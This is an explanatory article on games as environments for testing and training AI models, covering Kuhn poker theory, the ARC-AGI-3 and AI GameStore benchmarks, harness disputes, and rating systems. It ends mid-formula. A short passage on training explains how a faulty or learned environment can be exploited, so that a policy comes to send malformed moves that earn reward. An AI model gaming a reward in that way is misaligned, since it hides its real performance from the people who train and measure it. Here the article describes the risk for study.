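# Games as environments for testing AI systems, training them and learning from people

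## What a game supplies to AI testing, training and human feedback

AI researchers have worked with games since the 1950s, when programmers wrote the first chess and checkers programs. A game has fixed rules, known players and an outcome that a program can read. Developers use games to measure what an AI system can do and how it behaves, to train systems on the results of their own play, and to collect human players' judgements. Most of these systems today are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and respond to text with text. Testing, training and human feedback place different demands on a game, so a game well suited to one can be poorly suited to another.

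### The parts of a game

A very small game is enough to show the parts. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn wanted a version of poker that he could solve completely. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut the pack to three cards, now usually a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws a card; the last card stays hidden. The first player either checks, which means passing without a bet, or bets one chip. A player who faces a bet can call, by matching it, or fold and lose the ante. The betting can run in only five ways:

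| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | folds | second player wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bets | folds | | first player wins 1 chip |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 chips |

With six possible deals, that makes thirty possible plays.

The program that runs a game is its environment. It holds the state, which is everything true of the game at a given moment. In Kuhn poker, the state is both players' cards and the betting so far. The environment sends each player an observation, the part of the state that player may see, and accepts an action, such as a check or a bet. The rules then determine the next state. The environment also returns a reward, a number such as the chips won or lost. One play from deal to payout is an episode, and the record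 of its observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory. A policy is the rule a player uses to choose actions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each action. The probabilities matter because good poker play is partly random.

A language model can only read and write text, so it needs one more piece of software to play a game. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* calls this a harness and describes it as the framework that connects a model to the game environment and enforces the rules. A game score depends on both the model and the harness, and some harnesses give the model much more help than others. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had small models read the state of a game as text and put their move inside a marked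 box. A model that sent an illegal move got a chance to correct it and lost the match if it failed to. *PokerSkill* (2026) compares the same frontier models at full-size poker under two arrangements. In one, the model sees the game state and a generic instruction. In the other, software also computes features of the hand before each move, retrieves matching advice from a library and checks the model's reply. The experimenters also ran the library with no language model to find out how much of the play came from the advice.

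Chess, tic-tac-toe and Nim (in which players take objects from piles) are games of perfect information because both players see the whole state. Kuhn poker is a game of imperfect information. A first player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Game theorists call a set of situations that a player cannot tell apart an information set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts twelve information sets in Kuhn poker, six for each player.

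Games also differ in how the players' interests relate. Kuhn poker is zero-sum, because every chip one player wins is a chip the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The scoring rule can remove the shared interest and turn the game into a contest. In the ten-round version that Cheng and colleagues used, the player with the higher total wins the match. Finishing with 30 points each is therefore a draw, as is finishing with 10 each, and a player can win by defecting once while the other cooperates if their choices match in every other round.

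Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use rewards to improve a policy. A model plays many episodes, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely, without anyone having to tell the model which move was right. The procedure tries to raise the expected return, the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model produce several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average.

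### What perfect play looks like

Kuhn's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The second player has exactly one equilibrium policy. It always bets or calls with the king, bluffs with the jack one time in three after a check, and calls a bet with the queen one time in three.

One in three is the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for a first player who has checked a queen and now faces a bet. The second player always bets with a king and bets a third of the time with a jack, so three in four of these bets come from a king. Calling therefore wins 2 chips one time in four and loses 2 chips three times in four, an average loss of 1 chip, the same as folding. The first player should always fold the queen if the second player bluffs less often than this, and always call if the second player bluffs more often.

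The first player has a family of equilibrium policies. The probability of an opening bluff with the jack, α, can be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. The first player must then open with a bet on the king with probability 3α and call with the queen with probability α + 1/3. With every policy in the family, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first.

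### One hand as test, training signal and human record

Because the solution is known, a hand of Kuhn poker can be a test item with an exact answer. The usual measure is exploitability, the amount that a perfect opponent could win from a player's mistakes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a set of policies as the average, over the players, of what each could gain by switching to a best reply. For two players:

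e = ½ [(b₁ − u₁) + (b₂ − u₂)]

Here u is what a player currently earns per hand, and b is what that player would earn with the best possible reply to the other player's policy. The value is zero only at an equilibrium.

Suppose the second player never bluffs but otherwise follows Kuhn's solution. A first player who notices can bet every king and fold every queen to a bet, winning 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. If the actual first player follows Kuhn's solution, the formula gives e = 1/18, but the match result would not reveal the flaw. Against an equilibrium first player, never bluffing with a jack earns as much as bluffing at the correct rate, so the second player still collects the usual 1/18. Results against weak opponents can mislead in another way. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* points out that scores against fixed opponents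 can reward a brittle player that has found one opponent's particular flaw.

Models depart from the solution in ways that a win count doesn't show. Cheng and colleagues had three small open-weight models play Kuhn poker against themselves and recorded what each did when it could check or bet. In English, Gemma bet the jack 1.3% of the time, Qwen 23.3% and Ministral 47.7%. When both sides follow Kuhn's solution, the rate across both seats is between a sixth and a third, so Qwen's looks about right. But Qwen also bet the queen 80.1% of the time, and an equilibrium player never bets it. The comparison is loose because the matches lasted three hands and went to whoever held more chips at the end, which gave a player who was behind reason to gamble. Still, it is hard to see how that would justify betting the queen so often.

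For training, the same hand supplies a reward of plus one chip or minus two. Calculating the reward requires a correct record of who won, but not a solution to the game. However, the reward is noisy. A player who calls with the queen at the right rate still loses three out of four of those calls against a correct opponent, so one hand provides almost no information and training needs very many hands.

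What an agent learns from the reward also depends on its opponents. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent partly against deliberately flawed opponents and let it look back over earlier hands. Against those opponents at Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 big blinds a hand (the big blind is poker's standard unit of wager), while an agent trained only against its own past versions won about 0.03. The equilibrium strategy is safe against everyone, but it wins less than it could against a bad player. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models through self-play on zero-sum games in the hope of improving their reasoning in general, which is a much larger claim than improving their poker.

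When people play a game, the trajectory records human choices. There seem to be no human data on Kuhn's exact game, but there are experiments on similar ones. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (1997), thirty pairs of people played three small poker games in which one player knew more than the other. The informed players bluffed less often than the equilibrium for risk-neutral players requires, and the uninformed players called too often. It is less clear why. People may bluff too little because they dislike risk, have misjudged the odds, or are uneasy about deceiving someone. Their choices are also harder to interpret because they may depend on the opponent's habits. In *Bluffing and betting behavior in a simplified poker game* (2009), 120 people instead faced a computer that played either the equilibrium or a learning algorithm built to exploit poor play,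 so the experimenters controlled how the opponent played.

### A short history

For most of the history of AI, game-playing systems specialized in one game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from early chess and checkers programs, including Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. These programs worked from explicit rules and a compact description of the board. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train systems that chose actions directly from the pixels of Atari video games. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero combined learned judgements of moves and positions with search and self-play. AlphaZero's training procedure worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own training run and produced its own network. Reusing a training procedure like this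 is different from applying an already trained policy to an unfamiliar game.

Meanwhile other researchers had begun to value games for what their human players produced. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish presented the ESP Game in 2004. In it, two strangers saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word, which then became a label for the picture.

Language models reversed the older order of work, because they are trained on text, including rule books and strategy guides, before researchers try them on games that nobody built them for. When Google launched its Game Arena in 2025, it wrote that specialised engines would beat every frontier language model without a doubt. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested eight models, mostly of the 2024–25 generation, against CFR+, an algorithm that converges on equilibrium play. All eight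 lost to it at Leduc hold'em, a game somewhat larger than Kuhn poker. The smallest model lost 114 chips over 100 games, but GPT-4o and o4-mini lost only 8 each, a margin that luck could easily produce. By March 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) had reported a clear upward trend in language models' performance at full-size two-player poker. It also found that the models varied their play too little with a given hand, which probably made them easy to exploit. Newer models have appeared since, and the current generation is also tested on games without written instructions, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, where a player must first discover the goal.

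### What each use requires

A test needs fresh situations and a fair score. Kuhn's solution to his poker game has been in print for 75 years, so a model that bluffs one time in three may have seen it in training. A tester can change the stakes, because Kuhn solved the game for other stakes in the same paper. If the ante rises to two chips and the bet stays at one, the second player's correct bluffing rate falls from one in three to one in five. A fair score is harder to get. Cheng and colleagues had Qwen play Nim in several languages. The winning strategy appeared about equally often in its English and French logs, yet it made the one winning opening move in 80.8% of English games and 24.6% of French ones. The rules and piles were the same, so a score in either language alone would misstate what the model can do.

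Training needs a reward that is hard to corrupt. If the environment's code mistakenly awarded a chip for every malformed move, a tester would probably notice the odd scores and fix the code. A training procedure would produce a model that sends malformed moves, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. The danger is greater when the environment is a learned imitation of a game because, as Luo and colleagues note, a policy can exploit the imitation's errors.

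A game yields useful human feedback only if players understand the rules and either want to play or are paid and play attentively. The game must also offer the choice the researcher wants to study, and that choice must be good evidence for the researcher's question. Poker rewards successful deception, so a player's bluffs show how that person plays poker but are poor evidence of whether the same person would want an AI system to deceive anyone.

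## Building a game into a test: sourcing, interface and human baseline

Before a model plays, a tester must choose or write the games, decide what the model sees and how it can act, limit the length of play and measure how well people play. These decisions can change a score as much as moving to a new generation of models. Two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from 2026 show how far testers' choices can differ. AI GameStore consists of copies of popular phone and computer games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that its makers wrote for the test, and players get no instructions.

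### Finding or writing the games

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) chose commercial games because people design them for other people to learn and enjoy. They argue that games condense the skills people need in the rest of life, so a system that could learn any game people might invent would have something close to human general intelligence. Their first 100 games can't test a claim this broad, since most are casual games that a player can learn in a few minutes.

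The team started with the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in fifteen countries, a total of 7,500 entries, presumably with some games repeated across countries. They added 500 games from Steam, a shop for computer games. They then narrowed the list to 100 by keeping games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, and having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge how well each would convert. A suitable game had to work in a few minutes of play, run as JavaScript (the programming language of web pages), produce a numerical score and need little specialist knowledge, which counted against games like poker.

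Copyright keeps the original games out of a public benchmark, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new version of each one from a description. A language model also wrote test scripts and fixed the bugs they exposed. One of the researchers then played the game and typed in corrections until it worked well, which took 4.7 rounds on average. The process took about half an hour per game, which is quick enough for testers to replace games that models have mastered or may have seen in training. The copies also seem faithful. People who compared clips rated the copies' mechanics 85.6 on average for similarity to the source game and 16.8 for similarity to other games.

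Three annotators then rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, world-model learning (working out how the game's world behaves), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The ratings let the researchers sort a model's failures by ability. They only roughly indicate why a model failed, because a game that requires a lot of planning may also require a lot of memory.

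The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and prize competitions, wanted games that no model could have learned in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the 135 games the foundation's developers wrote, which contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the goal, so the player has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basic controls.

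The developers checked the games automatically. A program that presses keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the foundation allows lucky wins on opening levels. To keep the games different from one another, developers asked whether a single program could solve two of them. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

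Dialogue games need neither graphics nor a list of correct answers. Chalamalasetti and colleagues used them in *clembench* (2023), a framework for testing language models in conversation. In its version of the party game Taboo, one player describes a target word without using it or a few related words, and the other has three tries to guess it. Any description that obeys the rules and leads the partner to the word counts as good. A program called the game master passes messages between the players and checks them against the rules.

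This makes the test easier to adapt to other languages, because a tester can translate the instructions and word lists without writing new reference answers. The checking program may still need changes, because a forbidden word is harder to spot in a language whose words take many endings. Testing in more than one language seems worth the effort, since Qwen's results at Nim were very different in English and French.

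### What the model sees and how it acts

A model that plays a video game badly may have misread the screen, forgotten an earlier event or planned poorly. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *lmgame-Bench*. They chose six popular games, including platform games (in which the player runs and jumps), puzzles and story games. Their harness has perception, memory and reasoning modules that a tester can switch on or off separately. If a model plays much better with the perception module on, it was probably having trouble reading the screen. The 13 models they tested had difficulty extracting the state of a game from images, reflecting on earlier play, reasoning about space and time, and using long histories.

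Hu and colleagues also report that scores on individual games correlate with particular core abilities of language models. If so, a game could serve as a rough measure of an ability outside games. But 13 models is a small sample, and a correlation of 0.6 across that many has a 95% confidence interval from below 0.1 to above 0.8. Strong models also tend to do well at everything, so a game and another test can correlate without measuring the same ability.

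Most video games keep running while the player thinks, and a language model may need several seconds or longer for each reply. AI GameStore's harness therefore pauses the game after every second of play. During each pause, the model receives a description of the game, recent screenshots and actions, and its own notes from earlier turns. It returns updated notes and five lists of key presses, one for each fifth of the next second. The harness runs this cycle 120 times.

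The pause gives the model thinking time that human players don't have, but it also prevents the model from reacting to anything that happens within the second. To check whether slow reactions explained the low scores, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games. The models did about as badly at those, so slow reactions are probably not the main cause. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem because nothing changes until the player acts.

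A tester also needs a rule for illegal or unreadable moves. Cheng and colleagues let the model try to correct such a move, whereas clembench ends the episode if a reply is in the wrong format. Its headline score multiplies the share of episodes that a model plays to the end by the average quality of its play in them. A model that finishes 80% of its episodes with an average quality of 50 out of 100 scores 40, as does a model that finishes 50% with an average quality of 80. The two models would need different fixes, so a tester should report the completion rate and average quality as well as their product.

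Limits on play also differ. AI GameStore gives people and models two minutes of game time each, though a model often takes 20 minutes or more to play them. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The harness stops a model on a level once it has taken five times as many actions as the median person needed. The foundation set this limit mainly to save money, because testing one leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

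### Scoring play against people

AI GameStore's games award points on very different scales, so a model's score means little until someone has measured how people do. Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person played ten randomly chosen games for 120 seconds apiece, which works out at about eleven players per game. Nobody played the same game twice. Each model played every game three times, and the researchers converted its scores as follows:

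normalised score = clip(100 × model's score ÷ human median score, 1, 10,000)

The clip function sets any result below 1 to 1 and any result above 10,000 to 10,000. The overall score is the geometric mean of the n results, which is the nth root of their product. Using the geometric mean keeps a few enormous results from dominating the overall score.

Suppose the human medians in three games are 200, 50 and 30 points, and a model scores 100, 5 and 0. Its normalised scores are 50, 10 and 1, with the last raised from 0 to the lower limit of 1. The geometric mean is the cube root of 500, or about 7.9. An ordinary average would be about 20.

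The best of the seven models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, reached 8.5% of the human median. The differences among the top six were not statistically significant. Models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games and 10–30% on most of the others. They did worst on games that require memory, planning and learning a world model.

The exact figure depends partly on the formula's lower limit. If a model scored zero in a third of the games, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.1 would cut its overall score by more than half. People would still be far ahead, so only the size of the gap is uncertain. All seven models date from 2025, and newer models have improved so much on ARC-AGI-3 that the 8.5% is no guide to how they would do.

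ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs to finish a level on first meeting it. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took, the level score is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation squares the ratio so that a model earns little by trying moves blindly until something works. The cap at 1.15 limits the reward for finding an unintended shortcut. (The foundation's paper gives 115% as the highest level score, although its formula allows 1.15², or 132%.)

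Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, which earns 0.25, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or 33%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

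### What the human baseline means

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize foundation tested people at a centre in San Francisco. Members of the public came for 90-minute sessions and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got the same minimal instructions as the models, and nobody told them that the test had anything to do with AI. Each person had one attempt at each game. The foundation already had records of people playing three early games online, but it didn't use them for the baseline because it couldn't be sure that a player's first recorded game was really their first.

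Some participants rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones, apparently to collect the bonus on as many easy ones as possible. The foundation excluded their sessions.

The foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried. It revised or dropped games that failed this condition. The chance that a given person finishes a given game is much lower. In the published records for the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

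The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect it. A score of 100% therefore requires finishing every level in about as few actions as a typical successful player, which few people could do across all the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play records that the average human tester scored 48%.

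Earlier research found a similar gap on the first ARC benchmark, a set of static puzzles. In *H-ARC* (2024), at least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles within three attempts, but people averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation set. The first figure shows that nearly all the puzzles can be solved, but the average is the one to use when comparing a model with an ordinary person.

momom2, a commenter on an internet forum, read the ARC-AGI-3 paper and called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for models "basically p-hacking". The charge is that the foundation chose its measure to produce the result. It is fair as far as the human figure goes, but the measure doesn't explain the models' low scores. A model that finished every level at the slowest pace the action limit allows would still score about 4%. Scores below 1% mean that the models left most levels unfinished.

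The scoring rule affected how the models ranked. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize then found that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, however well the person played afterwards. It moved the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the original launch scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading at 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. In the foundation's April version of those scores, Opus leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%, but every model scores so close to zero that their order means very little.

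### Keeping the games unfamiliar

Contamination occurs when test material, or something very like it, gets into a model's training data. Testers usually keep most of their games secret to prevent it. AI GameStore publishes 10% of its games, and the ARC Prize Foundation publishes 25 of its 135. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' servers. It reserves the other 55 for its prize competition. Contamination was harder for Hu and colleagues to prevent in lmgame-Bench, because it uses popular games, which are likely to appear in training data. They standardised the prompts and took steps to reduce contamination.

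A score on public games is weak evidence of a system's ability. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of ARC-AGI-3's public games by replaying recorded human moves. For that reason, the foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. The public games are also easier than the private ones and share few mechanics with them.

Keeping a test's puzzles secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar ones. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In its reasoning about one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name. The foundation responded by making ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones.

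Training on similar games may still help. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. It also reports results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, where Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

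### Whether the harness belongs to the system

Scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly during 2026:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of play grows long, this harness replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. ARC Prize has also tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Luo and colleagues, so Astra's scores may not be the latest.

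The dispute over these settings began before Astra. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 replays by two earlier models and published them with the models' reasoning. OpenAI then examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in a similar way. The company was puzzled that a model that had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed scored 7.8% on simple-looking puzzles. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters.

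GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output, when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI reports the gain for both settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games, so its score isn't comparable with Sol's, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* sets the two side by side.

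OpenAI argues that these settings are part of the product. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. A test without these settings measures a system that few customers would use. The comparison with people supports OpenAI's argument, because a human player remembers the plan behind the last move.

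The foundation argues that a harness can contain a lot of human problem-solving, which a generally intelligent system shouldn't need. A shared, minimal interface also lets testers compare models from different companies. The foundation had evidence that specially built harnesses give uneven results. It hired researchers to build harnesses with three public games in mind, then tried them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked from, so a harness can help enormously with one unfamiliar game and do nothing for another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, but the tr87 result is an exception.

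Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a much more elaborate harness, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan moves. They report 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified these scores. The procedure also favoured high scores, because whenever a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, the results suggest that models that scored poorly with the official harness could solve many of the games with enough help.

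François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has since distinguished between the two kinds of help. The Decoder reports that he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction seems right, because memory across moves is part of how a deployed system works, while a strategy written by someone who has studied the games is that person's work. Tools such as a code interpreter are harder to classify. Customers can use them, but ARC Prize points out that its human testers had none.

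Astra's detailed results show how much its scores depend on memory. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did worse with low effort than with none. With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including none. The two headline scores also come from different levels of effort. At the maximum level, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000. The cheaper run still cost over $300 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses.

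Both the harness and the model contributed to Astra's 99.9%, although Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar settings in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The harness let Astra use an ability that Sol apparently had to a much smaller degree. The Standard result is still better for comparing companies' models, and the Provider Adapter result is closer to what a customer would get.

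With the Provider Adapter harness, ARC-AGI-3 can measure almost no further progress. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world.

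## Turning match results into ratings, and what the ratings predict

A test with a maximum score stops separating models once their scores get close to the maximum, as GPT-6 Astra's has on ARC-AGI-3. Matches between models have no maximum score, because the opponents improve too. But win rates alone don't rank the players, because a model that won 60% of its games may have faced weaker opponents than one that won 50%. A rating system adjusts for the strength of the opponents and gives each player a single number.

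### Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill

The best-known system comes from human chess, where the physicist Arpad Elo devised it. It counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and it predicts a player's average score from the gap between two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A player rated 1600 should therefore score 0.64 on average against a player rated 1500. After each game the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 32, the stronger player gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points, for a win and loses about 20.5 for a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so a 1600 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a 1600 on another.

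The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each player a positive strength γ. The probability that player i beats player j is:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If we define a rating as 400 × log₁₀ γ, where γ is a player's strength, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes Elo's. Elo updates ratings after each game, so recent games count for more, which makes sense for people who improve with practice. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games at once to find the strengths that make the whole set of results most likely. This better suits a language model whose parameters stay fixed between games. Many AI leaderboards fit Bradley-Terry strengths, convert them to Elo's scale and call the result an Elo rating.

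TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed to match players in online games, keeps an estimate of each player's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. A newcomer has a large σ, so the first few results change their rating a lot. TrueSkill also handles teams and games with more than two players, which the basic Elo formula doesn't cover.

### Live ratings on TextArena

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses TrueSkill to rate models that play its public collection of text games online. At publication, the collection had 74 games: 16 for one player, 47 for two and 11 for larger groups. The site had rated 283 models, many of them submitted by outside researchers. Every model starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and the site updates that model's rating after each online match. In the team's own experiments, TrueSkill reached a reliable estimate faster than Elo.

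People can also play, and they all share one leaderboard entry called Humanity. This is a much looser baseline than the human one for ARC-AGI-3, where the testers recruited people and controlled how they encountered each game. Humanity mixes experts with first-time visitors, and the mix can change from month to month, so a model that ranks above it has done better than the people who happened to play.

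TextArena also estimates ten "soft skills", such as bluffing, persuasion and memory. The designers tagged each game with up to five skills and weighted each tag. A model's score for a skill is the weighted average of its ratings in the games tagged with it. A bluffing score therefore measures success at games that the designers associate with bluffing, and a model can do badly at those for other reasons. For example, Guertler and colleagues found that some reasoning models revealed their own cards or secret roles during play, apparently because they had misunderstood the format.

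### How a copy can change a ranking

Any rating that averages over opponents depends on who the opponents are. Take three agents, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so each averages 1/2. Now add a second copy of rock:

| Agent | Against rock | Against other rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
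|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (each copy) | | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | | 0 | 2/3 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 | 1 | | 1/3 |

Paper now leads and scissors comes last, although no agent has changed. A Bradley-Terry fit to these results puts paper about 183 points above scissors, which implies that paper should score 74% against scissors, an opponent it always loses to. No set of ratings can describe this game properly, because a single scale cannot represent a cycle in which each player beats the next.

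*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rating that does not change when duplicates are added. It addresses leaderboards where users submit prompts and a judge compares two models' answers. If many prompts test the same skill, a model raises its rating most by improving at that skill. In the paper's simulation, developers who kept maximising Elo produced increasingly specialised models.

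Their solution treats the evaluation itself as a game. In the rock-paper-scissors case, imagine two players who each choose an agent to play for them. At equilibrium, each chooses rock, paper and scissors a third of the time. If there are two rocks, they share rock's third between them. An agent's rating is the change in a player's average payoff from always choosing that agent while the others keep to the equilibrium:

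rating of a = u(a, others at equilibrium) − u(equilibrium)

Every agent gets a rating of zero, with or without the second rock. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an agent that lost to every other agent would be rated −1. No agent can have a positive rating, because no player can gain by departing from an equilibrium.

To rate language models, Liu and colleagues used a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. The king's payoff runs from −1 to 1, depending on which answer the judge prefers and how strongly. The rebel gets the opposite, except that it always gets −1 for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player gets the absolute value of the king's payoff, which rewards it for choosing prompts that separate strong models. A model's rating is the king's expected payoff from choosing it.

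A game like this can have many equilibria, so the method needs a rule for selecting one. A standard rule starts from the most even spread of choices, but it counts every copy separately. With one option A and nine copies of option B, an even spread puts 90% of the probability on B. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual measure of evenness with one that groups similar options. For exact copies, the version they used to select equilibria reduces to:

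H = 1 − Σ m²

Here m is the total probability of each group of copies. H is highest when A has half the probability and the nine Bs share the other half in any proportion.

The team tested the ratings on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added repeats of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 repeats, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even after 500. This is good evidence that the method resists copies, but not that Gemini deserved first place, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although near-copies shifted the ranking gradually in the team's tests.

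An average is still the right measure when a test repeats similar items because they are common in real use. For example, a company whose customers mostly ask about tax law wants tax questions to count heavily. Equilibrium ratings make more sense when the number of similar items reflects only how someone happened to compile the test.

### Luck and the number of hands

Even a perfect formula gives a poor ranking if luck decided most of the results. A rough guide to the number of poker hands needed to detect a player's advantage is:

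n ≈ (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ edge)²

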